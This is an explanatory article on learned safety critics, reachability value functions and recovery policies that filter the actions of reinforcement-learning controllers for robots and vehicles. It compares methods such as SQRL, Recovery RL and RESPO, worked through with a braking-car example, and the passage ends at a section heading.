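# Learned safety critics and recovery policies as long-horizon action filters

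## What does a safety filter look ahead for, and why learn a critic?

A safety filter checks each action an autonomous system is about to take and either allows it or replaces it. Many controllers for robots and vehicles work well but have no formal guarantee of safety. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter as a common remedy that sits between the controller and the machine and ideally changes the controller's actions only when safety requires it.

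Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. An action is what the controller does next, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. A constraint violation is entry into a state that the designer has ruled out, such as contact with a wall. The task policy chooses actions to carry out the task, and the filter checks them. When the filter rejects an action, a recovery policy takes over and is meant to return the system to safety. The composite policy is the combination of task policy, filter and recovery policy that the machine actually executes.

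Besides the recovery policy, a filter needs a monitor that decides whether a proposed action is safe. The monitor is the difficult part because an action can violate no constraint now and still steer the system into states where catastrophe is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) identifies as the basic problem of safety-critical control. One of its examples is a conversation in which an AI system should amend its advice in advance to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

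### Failed states and doomed states

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall at 10 m/s, with brakes that remove 5 m/s of speed every second. It needs 10/5 = 2 seconds to stop and covers 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres in that time. A filter projects the car's position half a second ahead at its current speed and brakes if the projection reaches the wall. The car travels 5 metres in half a second, so the filter starts braking 5 metres from the wall, which is half the distance the car needs, and the car hits the wall at about 7 m/s.

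A car that needs 10 metres to stop under full braking will hit a wall 9 metres ahead, even though a check for contact would not yet find a problem. The point of no return is the last moment at which some available action still avoids the violation. This car reaches it 10 metres from the wall.

*Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) makes the distinction exact by dividing all states into three sets. Unsafe states are those the designer has listed as violations. Safe states are those from which some controller can avoid violations indefinitely. The remaining states are irrecoverable, meaning they are not violations themselves but lead to one whatever the controller does. A state is k-irrecoverable if the violation will happen within k steps. With steps of half a second, the car is 2-irrecoverable at 5 metres and 4-irrecoverable just inside the 10-metre line.

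The depth matters because it sets how far ahead a filter has to look. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that the depth has an upper limit, so a violation always follows an irrecoverable state within a bounded time. Then a perfect planner with a long enough lookahead has at least some chance of avoiding irrecoverable states as well as unsafe ones. For the car, top speed fixes the limit. At 20 m/s it needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. Doubling the speed doubles the warning time it needs and quadruples the distance. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) computes the same effect for a small vehicle on a race track, where the set of safe positions shrinks inward from the track's edge as the vehicle goes faster.

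A designer can usually list the violations, but listing the doomed states takes knowledge of how the system moves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* explicitly does not require the engineer to list those states, so they have to be found another way.

### A rule, a rollout or a critic

The simplest monitor is a rule on the next state. It needs only a one-step prediction and almost no computation, but it misses every doomed state more than one step from the violation. For the car, we can fix this by replacing "no contact in the next half second" with "distance to the wall greater than v²/(2a)", where v is the speed and a is the maximum braking deceleration. Checking a single state then accounts for the entire braking manoeuvre. Control theorists call a function that does this a safety certificate. Wang and colleagues describe a certificate as replacing a condition on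 whole trajectories with one that can be verified one state at a time.

Finding one is hard. High-school physics gives the formula for a car on a straight road, but there is no general formula for all systems. The classical numerical method instead computes the answer on a grid that covers every possible state. The race-track vehicle's state has five dimensions, so a grid with 100 points per dimension needs ten billion points. For a robot hand, or a machine that relies on camera images, the grid would be too large to compute.

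A second kind of monitor checks a proposed action by simulating what follows. It runs a model of the system through that action and then through a fixed recovery policy, and it accepts the action only if the simulated trajectory, called a rollout, contains no violations. In model predictive shielding, which *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) builds on, the rollout runs for a fixed number of steps and must end in a safe equilibrium, such as a standstill.

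Starting the rollout with the proposed action matters. Suppose the filter decides every half second and the car is 12 metres from the wall. Braking now would stop it 2 metres short. If the filter lets the car drive on, the next decision comes at 7 metres, too late to stop. A rollout that includes the half second of driving predicts the crash, so the filter rejects the action at 12 metres.

The filter's decisions also depend on the condition required at the end of the rollout. If a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes fully from 8 metres away from a wall, after one second it is still moving at 5 m/s with half a metre left. A one-second filter that checks only for contact would pass this state. Requiring the car to be at a standstill by the end would prevent that error, but the car cannot stop from 10 m/s in one second, so the filter would reject every state at that speed, even on an empty road.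 More generally, Kim and colleagues explain that the rollout must end in a set of states where the recovery policy can keep the system safe forever, and that a longer rollout enlarges the region from which the filter can certify a return to that set. They also note that the filter can be too cautious even with a long rollout, because it tests whether the recovery manoeuvre would work and so may interfere with a task policy that would have stayed safe by other means.

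*Policy Library CBF* (2026) calls unlimited rollouts generally impractical at run time and limits them to a finite length. It adds that a suitable terminal set is hard to construct in advance when the system discovers its surroundings as it goes. The computation needed to simulate one fixed recovery policy grows roughly in proportion to the rollout's length. Searching among alternative recovery actions takes far more computation. Banerjee and colleagues note that it grows exponentially with the depth of the search, though they find a fairly short search enough in practice.

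*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested a simulation-based filter on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. The filter ran each planned motion through an exact copy of the simulator for half a second and, if it predicted a violation, tried up to 15 alternatives. On two families of simulated manipulation tasks, it raised the share of episodes without a violation by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points. The robot acted for only 0.25 seconds per decision, but on an eight-processor machine the check took an average of 0.3 to 0.4 seconds when the first motion was safe and 5 to 8 seconds when it was not. Better hardware would narrow this gap, but the filter looked only half a second ahead and used a perfect model, which no robot outside a simulator has.

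### Folding the future into one number

The third kind of monitor is a safety critic, a learned function that takes a state, or a state and an action, and returns a single number estimating future constraint violation. At run time, the filter evaluates the critic once and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a veto threshold. Because the critic is trained in advance to predict violations, the filter runs no simulation, and the compute needed for the check does not depend on how far off the danger is.

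The value function makes this possible. For each state, it gives the total future reward or cost that a policy can expect from there. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that an equation involving only a single step determines these values, even though they sum over an endless future. In this equation, the value of a state equals the current cost plus the value of the next state. A Bellman backup uses the right-hand side of the equation to correct the estimate on the left.

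Most methods also multiply the next state's value by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later outcomes less weight. Suppose the car drives at the wall without braking, covering 5 metres in each half-second step. Contact has a cost of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the initial estimate is 0 everywhere else. The first backup at 5 metres gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A backup at 10 metres then gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and one at 15 metres gives 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. If the outcome is uncertain, the backup averages over the possible next states. A state that leads with probability 0.2 to a state valued at 0.9, and otherwise to one valued at 0, receives 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.162.

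The estimate at 15 metres reflects a collision three steps away, even though each backup covered only one step. Training the estimate for one state on the current estimate for the next is called bootstrapping. It lets a critic learn about distant dangers from single recorded steps, without a model of the system. It also makes the accuracy of each estimate depend on the accuracy of the estimate for the next state.

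A value is always defined for a particular policy. At 15 metres, the car's value is 0.729 under a policy that never brakes and 0 under one that brakes at once, so a critic's output means little unless the reader knows which policy it evaluates.

A learned critic could therefore assess long-term risk with about as little computation as a one-step check, even in systems too complex for a formula or a grid. One drawback is how it must be trained. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) observes that learning risk in this way requires repeated visits to error states, such as car collisions and helicopter crashes. The other drawback is that the critic only estimates risk, so a low risk estimate does not prove that an action is safe.

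The learned critics in Bolla's experiments could identify dangerous states but learned very little about which actions led to danger. They distinguished dangerous situations from harmless ones fairly well, scoring 0.778 to 0.864 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a critic given only the state, and not the proposed action, did as well as the best of them. When the critics that were also given the action ranked 16 candidate actions in the same state, they scored only 0.551 to 0.560. Fewer than 4% of the training decisions contained both safe and unsafe candidates, so the critics had little data from which to learn ranking. They also predicted only half a second ahead. A filter can still use such a critic by handing every dangerous state to a recovery policy, but it will then block safe actions along with unsafe ones.

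### From risk functions to vetoes

The idea predates deep learning in robotics. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011, first published in 2005), Geibel and Wysotzki defined risk as the probability that a policy ends in an error state. They showed that this probability is a value function with a cost of 1 for an error and a discount factor of 1, and used it to control a feed tank upstream of a distillation column. Their risk estimate shaped the policy during learning rather than vetoing single actions.

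Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues used this veto in *Leave no Trace* (2017). They trained a second policy to return the robot to its starting position and checked each action of the task policy against it. If the estimated prospects of a successful reset fell below a threshold, the action was rejected and the reset policy took control. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning of the task. In 2020, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, in *Learning to be Safe*, and Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, in *Recovery RL*, trained critics to predict failure itself.

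Geibel and Wysotzki had already run into the difficulty with discounting. Their algorithm could oscillate when risk and reward had different discount factors. To fix this, they proposed a discounted risk, which they noted gives more weight to errors in the near future. The usual reasons for discounting have little to do with safety. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) lists uncertainty about the future, the preference of people and animals for immediate reward, the interest that early money earns, and easier mathematics. Uncertainty may be a fair reason to discount a distant crash, but the others are not, because a crash four seconds away is as bad as one a second away, and the earlier warning is more useful.

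With a discount factor of 1, a perfect critic of this kind would return the probability of ever violating the constraint. With a factor below 1, the formula still covers an unlimited future, but the filter acts only when the critic's value exceeds its veto threshold. For the car that never brakes, a threshold of 0.8 triggers the first veto at 10 metres, exactly at the point of no return. A threshold of 0.85 delays the first veto until 5 metres, where the half-second rule braked. In both cases, the value at 15 metres is 0.729, which is a correct discounted estimate of a real collision but too low to trigger a veto. The critic's effective horizon is the largest number of steps before a violation at which its value still crosses the threshold. Whether a learned critic is a long-horizon filter depends on how long that horizon is in practice, and on whether it extends back beyond the point of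 no return.

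## How do critics that predict the probability of failure work?

A failure-probability critic learns from a yes-or-no label on each recorded step. The label c is 1 if the state violates the constraint and 0 if it does not, and an episode ends at its first violation. The critic Q then obeys this equation:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the current state, a is the action taken in it, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy chooses there, and γ is the discount factor. E is the average over possible next states and actions. In a violating state, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so the value is 1. In any other state, the value is the discounted average of the values one step later.

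Let p₁ be the probability that the first violation comes at the next step, p₂ the probability that it comes at the step after that, and so on. For a state that is not yet a violation, repeatedly substituting the equation into itself gives Q = γp₁ + γ²p₂ + γ³p₃ + …. With γ = 1, Q is p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …, which is the probability of ever violating the constraint, because an episode can have only one first violation.

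The factor (1 − c) prevents double counting. Without it, and without the rule that episodes end on violation, a robot that spent five steps in a forbidden zone would add 5 to the total, and Q would be the expected number of violating steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for episodes of fixed length and γ = 1, a suitable limit on this expected number also limits the probability of a violation, because the count is at least 1 whenever a violation occurs. The limit is stricter than necessary, since one long violation counts as much as several short ones. With γ below 1, the probability can exceed the guaranteed bound by a small amount proportional to 1 − γ.

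Discounting can hide a large risk that is spread over time. A robot with a 1% chance of falling at every step has a 63% chance of falling within 100 steps and is certain to fall eventually. With γ = 1, Q is 1. With γ = 0.9, the equation becomes Q = 0.9 × (0.01 + 0.99 × Q), which gives Q = 0.083, so a filter with a veto threshold of 0.1 would never stop the robot.

### Training on recorded steps

Without a model of the system, nobody can compute the average in the equation directly. Training replaces it with samples. Each recorded step supplies s, a, s′ and c, from which the learning algorithm forms a target:

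y = c + (1 − c) · γ · Q̄(s′, a′)

It then adjusts the critic, usually a neural network, to reduce the squared error (Q(s, a) − y)². Over many records, this moves the estimate towards the average target, which is the right-hand side of the original equation. Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic called a target network. If the critic computed its own targets, every adjustment would also change them. Thananjeyan and colleagues also limit the network's output to the range from 0 to 1 so that it can represent a probability.

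The record contains everything in the target except a′, so the algorithm needs a policy to choose the action in s′. A value holds only for one policy. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) likewise defines the set of states that will stay safe separately for each policy. Designers of failure-probability critics therefore have to decide which policy the critic's predictions should assume, and they have done so in several ways.

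### SQRL and the problem of reckless data

Srinivasan and colleagues' method, SQRL ("safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning"), has two phases. During pre-training, the robot practises an easier task where failures are tolerable, for example in simulation or at low speed, and the critic learns from those failures. During fine-tuning, the robot learns the target task while the critic filters its actions.

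At each step, the filter samples several actions from the task policy and discards those whose critic value is above the threshold. It picks one of the rest, favouring those with higher probability under the task policy. SQRL has no separate recovery policy, so if no action passes, the filter executes the one with the lowest critic value. In the experiments, these last-resort actions typically steadied the robot but left it unable to earn much reward for the rest of the episode. Fine-tuning also penalises the task policy for proposing actions with high critic values, which should reduce the number of discarded actions over time.

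In pre-training, the critic needs data with a wide range of failures. A policy that is still close to random produces plenty of them, but its data also make cautious actions look dangerous. In the earlier car example, driving on for half a second from 20 metres away is harmless if the driver then brakes, but if the driver in the data never brakes, a critic with γ = 0.9 gives that action a value of 0.9⁴ = 0.656.

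Srinivasan and colleagues define the critic's value under the policy that the critic itself constrains. Filtered behaviour then follows a safe action, so the critic does not rate that action as risky because of unsafe actions an unfiltered policy might take later. They train the critic on a small store of recent trajectories from the filtered policy. During pre-training, they also favour actions just below the threshold, because these give the most information about where the boundary between safe and unsafe actions lies.

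This definition is circular, because the critic decides which actions the policy may take, and those actions determine what the critic should predict. Early in training, the critic rated most actions as likely to fail, and the filter rejected safe ones. In an appendix, Srinivasan and colleagues report that they worked around this by drawing a′ from the unfiltered policy when computing the target. The recorded states still come from filtered behaviour, but repeated backups push the estimates towards the risk of running without a filter. Estimating this risk instead of the one the method defines can bring back some of the pessimism that the definition was meant to remove.

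The critic still reduced failures in experiments. A simulated four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 m/s fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk at 0.4 m/s. Without the critic, it fell about three times as often. A simulated hand learning to turn a cube dropped it less often than with any competing method, although the version without a critic became better at the task. The threshold also gave the designer some control over how much risk to accept. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent took the long way round at a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge at 0.2.

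### What SQRL's safety theorem assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that, under four assumptions, every policy that arises during SQRL's fine-tuning has a discounted failure probability no higher than the threshold. The proof is by contradiction. A filtered policy that exceeded the threshold would at some point have to take an action whose true value was too high, but the filter would already have rejected that action. They say they make these assumptions for the analysis, not in their experiments.

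The theorem depends most on the assumption that, after pre-training, the critic gives the true failure probability for every state-action pair the robot has experienced. It also assumes that pre-training covers every state and action the robot will meet in fine-tuning. Together these assumptions make the critic exact wherever the filter consults it, which means the proof assumes that the hardest part of the problem is already solved. The theorem gives no weaker bound for a critic that is wrong by, say, 0.05. The coverage assumption is also doubtful for the four-legged robot, which later walked a third faster than it had in pre-training and, in another test, walked on ground with 25% more friction.

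Even a critic that is exact for the original task policy may be wrong after fine-tuning, because the new policy may favour permitted actions that the old one rarely chose. Small risks that are each acceptable could then add up. The theorem's assumption rules this out by requiring that any action that can cause a failure at the next step does so with a probability above the threshold. Apart from a correction for discounting, the filter then removes every such action, so small risks never arise. The robot with a 1% chance of falling per step violates this assumption for any threshold of 1% or more.

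Finally, the theorem assumes that in every state that is not yet a violation, some action has a chance of leading to another such state. In a system without randomness, this means there are no doomed states, because the agent could avoid a violation forever by always choosing such an action. The assumption fails for the car that is already inside its braking distance.

The theorem establishes that rejecting actions by their critic value is a coherent rule if the critic is perfect and the system has no small risks or dead ends. It gives no reason to believe that a trained critic is accurate, so the case for SQRL in practice depends on its experiments. The theorem's bound also applies only to the discounted probability of failure, which can be far below the actual probability.

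### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan and colleagues used the same equation, but when the critic rejects an action, their method switches to a recovery policy instead of searching for a better action from the task policy.

1. Researchers collect examples of violations before the task begins. In the navigation tasks, they placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. One such dataset had 8,000 recorded steps, of which 455 contained violations. The examples do not have to show anyone completing the task.
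2. The critic learns from these examples, and so does the recovery policy, which learns to choose actions with low critic values.
3. When the task begins, the task policy proposes an action at each step and the critic evaluates it. All state-action pairs with a value above the threshold make up the recovery set. If the proposal falls in this set, the recovery policy acts instead.
4. The algorithm stores the outcome in two forms. The critic and the recovery policy learn from the action that the agent actually executed. The task policy learns from the same outcome, but with its own proposal recorded as the action.
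5. All three components update, and the process repeats at the next step.

The swap in step 4 is called relabelling. Suppose the task policy proposes moving forward, the filter rejects this, and the recovery policy moves the robot back. If the recorded action is "move back", the task policy learns nothing about its own proposal and may keep making it. With relabelling, the recorded action is "move forward" and the recorded outcome is that the robot moved back. The task policy then learns as if the filter were part of the environment, where dangerous proposals do not have their usual effect.

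The critic in Recovery RL estimates the risk of the composite policy, because that is the policy the agent executes. The estimate therefore doesn't count the risk of actions that the filter would have stopped. However, the risk being estimated can shift whenever the critic, the task policy or the recovery policy changes, because the composite policy depends on all three. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that the task policy's effective environment can change even within a single episode, which makes learning difficult to analyse. They offer no formal safety guarantee and list one as future work.

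The experiments covered six simulated domains, with 10 random seeds each. Three were two-dimensional navigation tasks, one was a maze seen through images, and two required a gripper to pull out a block without toppling its neighbours. On a physical surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, the task was to bring the instrument's tip within 2 mm of a target without touching printed obstacles, using only camera images. Each algorithm ran three times on the robot.

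The main measure was the ratio of successes to violations accumulated over training, with 1 added to each count to avoid division by zero. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the best earlier method in simulation and 3 times higher on the robot. The five earlier methods, including SQRL, built safety into the training of a single policy. Four of them used the same pre-trained critic as Recovery RL, so the comparison mainly tests how to use a critic rather than how good the critic is.

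The size of Recovery RL's advantage is uncertain. The ratio is very sensitive when violations are rare: a run with 99 successes and no violations scores 100, and one violation cuts this to 50. Thananjeyan and colleagues also chose the discount factor and threshold to suit Recovery RL and used the same values for the other methods, though they tuned those methods' penalty settings separately. On the robot, they compared Recovery RL only with an unconstrained learner and one earlier safe method. Still, the separate counts of successes and violations mostly favor Recovery RL. It had at least about as many successes as the best alternative in every simulated domain except the one where the gripper also had to avoid a moving arm, and it was among the safest methods throughout.

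They then removed parts of the method in one of the block-extraction tasks. Performance fell sharply without pre-training on violations, but much less when they kept the pre-training and stopped updating the critic and recovery policy during the task. Most of the useful knowledge about danger therefore came from the examples collected in advance. The method still did well when these examples were reduced from 20,000 recorded steps to 1,000, and got worse only below 1,000. Without relabelling, it rarely completed the task.

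### Judging an action by the recovery policy's future

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) argue that the critic should not predict the risk of failure under the composite policy. Suppose the filter rejects actions with a risk above 10%, and an action with a 3% risk leads to a state where the task policy would choose a second action with an 8% risk, which the filter would allow. A critic for the composite policy, without discounting, gives the first action a risk of 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.08, or about 10.8%, so the filter rejects it. Yet the agent could stay within the threshold by taking the first action and not the second. If the critic instead assumes that the recovery policy takes over after the first action and adds no risk, it estimates 3%, and the filter allows the action.

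In their method, the filter estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes the proposed action once and then follows the safest available policy. As that policy improves, the set of permitted actions grows towards the largest set that the chosen risk limit can allow. The estimate no longer depends on the task policy's later actions, so the critic stays valid when the task policy changes.

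However, the critic no longer counts the risks the task policy will take later. In the example above, the filter would approve the 3% risk and then the 8% one, and over a long episode such approvals could add up to near-certain failure. Goodall and Belardinelli deal with this by giving each step its own threshold and requiring the thresholds to add up to no more than the total risk allowed. For a total of 5% over 100 steps, an even split allows 0.05% per step, and a learned critic would have to be very precise to enforce a limit that small. Goodall and Belardinelli say an even split is typically too conservative and prefer to keep a running budget, subtracting only the immediate risk of each action taken.

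They prove that the total risk stays within its limit for any task policy, provided the recovery policy is safe enough from the starting states and the filter can check each action correctly. This result is cleaner than SQRL's theorem, but it also depends on accurate risk estimates. Their strongest results are for problems small enough to store a separate value for every state and action. In grid worlds and a simplified Pac-Man, the method reached the required safety level in almost all cases, and most of the exceptions were in the larger environments. The baselines, which included Recovery RL, were less consistent as a group.

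Goodall and Belardinelli also doubt that relabelling is enough. Early in training, the filter may let through some unsafe actions that earn high rewards, and the task policy may keep proposing them. They therefore assign every rejected action a value of zero when training the task policy. Because they assume that rewards are never negative, a rejected action can then never be valued above a permitted one. Their doubt is consistent with the earlier ablation, which only compared relabelling with no relabelling.

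Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had already separated the critic from the task policy more simply in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*. Their training target always uses the next action that is safest according to the current critic. The resulting filter can guard any task policy, including one created after training. They tested it on two simulated vehicle-like systems and a soft robotic limb. Their guarantee also fails to hold when the learned values are not optimal, so they compensate with a stricter threshold.

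A critic that assumes the safest possible future can intervene too late. In the car example, it would block driving on only when no later braking could prevent the crash. This is ideal if its estimates are exact, because it intervenes only when it must, but if they are slightly too low, the veto comes when braking can no longer prevent the crash. The pessimism that SQRL was meant to remove causes false alarms, but it also leads to earlier warnings.

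### The approach by 2026

SQRL and Recovery RL now serve mainly as starting points and baselines. Later work has kept their division between a task policy and a recovery policy more than their particular critic. *SafeExplorer* (2026) compares recovery interventions with two standard algorithms that build the constraint into the training of a single policy. The recovery approach had the highest reward in all the environments and the fewest falls on the Go1, a four-legged robot. On two other simulated bodies, the differences in falls were within the noise.

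Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, kept the recovery policy but replaced the critic with a world model that predicts the task policy's next few steps. When they put Recovery RL's critic back, the number of failed episodes rose in all four simulated tasks, by 14% to 92%. The smallest rise may be due to chance, because results in that task varied widely between runs. The swap also changed both the prediction method and how far ahead it predicted, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered. On a real robot arm, their full method reduced failures during learning by an average of 73.1% compared with the same learning algorithm without failure avoidance.

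*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces the learned critic with a learned statistical model of the system, which includes an estimate of the model's uncertainty, to obtain firmer guarantees. The filter checks each action much as model predictive shielding does, but allows for that uncertainty. The paper proves a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, but the designer has to supply a backup controller and a safe region for it to return to. Recovery RL instead learns its recovery policy and its estimate of danger from examples.

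## How do critics that predict the worst future moment work?

A reachability critic predicts how bad the worst future moment will be. It requires a safety signal ℓ, a number for each state that is positive when the state violates the constraint. The value of a state is the highest ℓ from that moment on. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this value for a given policy. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) also describes a version for the safest possible policy, where the value is the lowest maximum ℓ that any course of action can achieve.

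The idea comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a branch of control theory for finding which states lead to a given set of states, here the violations. It is named after the differential equation that the value solves. Classical solvers use a grid of states and, according to the same survey, have worked in practice for systems with at most six dimensions.

Suppose the braking car is approaching a painted stop line instead of a wall, so that it can overshoot. Let ℓ be the car's distance past the line in metres, which is negative before the line. At 10 m/s the car needs 10 metres to stop. From 12 metres away, full braking stops it 2 metres short, so its value under the safest policy is −2. From 9 metres away, it overshoots by 1 metre even under full braking, so its value is +1. The sign shows whether the car can still avoid a violation, and the size is the margin in metres.

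The value under the safest policy is 0 at 10 metres, the last point at which the car can still stop before the line. Closer than that, the value is positive because the car will cross the line whatever action it takes. The value under another policy can turn positive earlier. A driver who always brakes at half strength needs 20 metres to stop, so the value for that driver changes sign at 20 metres, where a driver braking at full strength could still stop with 10 metres to spare.

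The filter judges an action by the value of the state it leads to. If the car at 12 metres drives on for half a second, it will be 7 metres from the line and will overshoot it by 3 metres, so the action has a value of +3 and the filter rejects it. The rollout filter also rejected this action, using simulation. An exact reachability critic has a natural veto threshold of 0, whereas someone has to choose the threshold for a failure-probability critic.

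### An equation with too many solutions

The value obeys a one-step equation, where s′ is the next state:

V(s) = max{ℓ(s), V(s′)}

The worst moment is either now or later, so a state's value is the larger of its current danger and the value of the next state, s′. The safest policy takes the action that leads to the s′ with the lowest value.

The usual way to solve such an equation is to start from a guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. For failure-probability critics with γ below 1, this works from any starting guess, because each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. This kind of update, called a contraction, has exactly one solution. The undiscounted maximum is not a contraction. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that it therefore loses the convergence guarantees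 that much of reinforcement learning relies on.

The equation can have incorrect solutions. For example, if a car is parked 20 metres before the line, its next state is the same as its current one, so the equation becomes V = max{−20, V}. The correct value, −20, satisfies this, but so does +5. A filter using +5 would treat the parked car as certain to cross the line, and repeating the update would never correct the value. Any constant at least as high as the highest possible signal also satisfies the equation in every state.

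In theory, starting with low estimates avoids this problem. If the first estimate is ℓ itself, each round accounts for one more future step, and the estimates rise to the correct values. But a neural network makes errors in both directions while it learns, and the maximum can preserve overestimates indefinitely.

### The discounted repair

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, made the value learnable by adding a discount factor:

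V(s) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s) + γ · max{ℓ(s), V(s′)}

The new value is a weighted average of the current signal and the old right-hand side. Changing V(s′) changes the maximum by at most the same amount, and γ shrinks that change, so the update is a contraction. For the parked car with γ = 0.9, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error. A wrong guess of +5 becomes 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5 after one round, then 0.25, then −1.775, and keeps falling towards −20.

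Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues had already obtained a contraction in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* by discounting the signal itself. According to the 2024 survey, the later equation converges faster. Fisac and colleagues checked their learned values against analytic and numerical solutions. They then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 dimensions, three times the practical limit for grid methods.

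Discounting also shifts the value towards the current signal. The car 9 metres from the line cannot stop in time, so its true value is +1. With decisions every half second and γ = 0.9, its discounted value under full braking is about −0.75, which wrongly classes it as safe. With γ = 0.99, the value is about +0.81. The discounted value approaches the true one as γ approaches 1, so the usual procedure is to raise γ during training. In Chen and colleagues' baseline, γ rose from 0.9 to 0.99.

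Training stability and accuracy conflict. At γ = 0.99, one round of updates is guaranteed to remove only 1% of the error, and at γ = 1 the update is no longer a contraction. Chen and colleagues propose λ-Reachability, which learns from several recorded steps at a time, partly to separate stability from accuracy.

Solanki and colleagues object more fundamentally that discounting a maximum misrepresents the true safe set. In the terms used here, they instead penalize only states that violate the constraint and define the value as the discounted sum of future penalties. A safe state then has a value of exactly 0, and a state from which violation is unavoidable has a positive value, whatever the discount. They prove this for the related problem of reaching a target and state that the proofs also apply to avoiding one.

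This resembles the critic that counts violating steps, with a veto threshold of zero. In theory, that threshold exactly separates states that lead to a violation from states that don't, but the separation is fragile in a learned critic. With γ = 0.9, a violation 50 steps away, counted as 1, adds about 0.005 to the value, which an ordinary network error could hide. The reachability value has more room for error in states well inside the safe set, because its values there are far below zero.

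### Margins, labels and noise

When the safety signal is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the discounted reachability equation gives 1 in a violating state and γ · V(s′) in any other state. A failure-probability critic has the same equation in a system without randomness. The practical differences between the two kinds of critic therefore come from the safety signal and how each critic handles randomness.

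A reachability critic's graded signal lets it rank safe states. Without randomness, a failure-probability critic gives 0 both to a car that will stop 5 metres short of the line and to one that will stop 10 centimetres short, while a reachability critic gives them −5 and −0.1. A designer who distrusts the reachability critic can require a 2-metre margin by moving the threshold to −2. A failure-probability threshold of 0.1 doesn't correspond to a physical margin, and with discounting it mixes how likely a violation is with how soon it will happen.

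The graded signal also makes more use of the data. If the label only records collisions, a robot that passes 5 centimetres from an obstacle gets the same label as one that passes 5 metres away. A distance signal records the near miss. The critic still needs some violations, or a reliable way to extrapolate to them, because data without violations contain no positive signals.

However, someone has to design the signal, whereas a yes-or-no label only requires a person or sensor that can recognise a failure. For a humanoid robot, Chen and colleagues built a balance signal from the height and orientation of its body, then added the distance to obstacles for a collision task. A signal that combines height and tilt has no single unit, so although zero still marks the boundary, a margin of 0.1 may mean different things in different states.

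Noise is a harder problem for the reachability critic. Suppose an action leaves the car 2 metres short of the line with probability 0.99 and 10 metres past it with probability 0.01. A critic that averages the worst signal would output 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × 10 = −1.88, which means safe by almost 2 metres. An undiscounted failure-probability critic would output 0.01, which the designer can compare with an acceptable risk.

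Control theorists usually plan for the worst disturbance. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as a game between a controller that tries to keep the system safe and an opponent that chooses the disturbances. The approach suits a drone in wind of limited strength. But if a very rare disturbance could cause a crash from almost any state, nearly every state would count as unsafe. For this reason, Ganai and colleagues warn that worst-case analysis can be too cautious.

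### RESPO and the return to probability

By 2023, researchers were trying to bring reachability to policies that choose actions at random. Ganai, Gong and colleagues, in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the worst signal with the likelihood of any future violation:

φ(s) = max{c(s), E[φ(s′)]}

Here c is again the yes-or-no violation label. Their training target multiplies the next value by a discount factor just below 1. They started from control theory, but their target is the same formula that Srinivasan and colleagues had used for SQRL in 2020.

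RESPO uses the estimated likelihood p to weigh two goals for the task policy during training, not to veto actions. With weight 1 − p, the policy learns to earn reward without violations, and with weight p, it learns to reduce the total discounted cost of future violations. The policy therefore has an incentive to return to safety from a state that is already unsafe.

The estimate should describe the safest policy, which is unknown when training starts. RESPO updates the estimate more slowly than the task policy so that it doesn't just reflect the current policy's mistakes. When the researchers made these updates much faster or slower in two robot navigation tasks, the policy became overcautious and earned less reward.

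In simulated tasks with up to 76 observed dimensions, RESPO generally earned the highest reward among the methods with safety constraints. In one task, where a robot had to press the right buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, an earlier method based on the worst future signal earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations.

The RESPO paper also argues that the worst future violation is a poor training signal. If a policy removes several small violations but keeps the largest one, the maximum does not change, so the policy gets no credit for the improvement. It could also add any number of smaller violations without raising the maximum. When the maximum replaced the discounted cost in RESPO, violations rose sharply. This objection matters less for a filter, whose main job is to act before the first violation.

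### Learning the value from camera images

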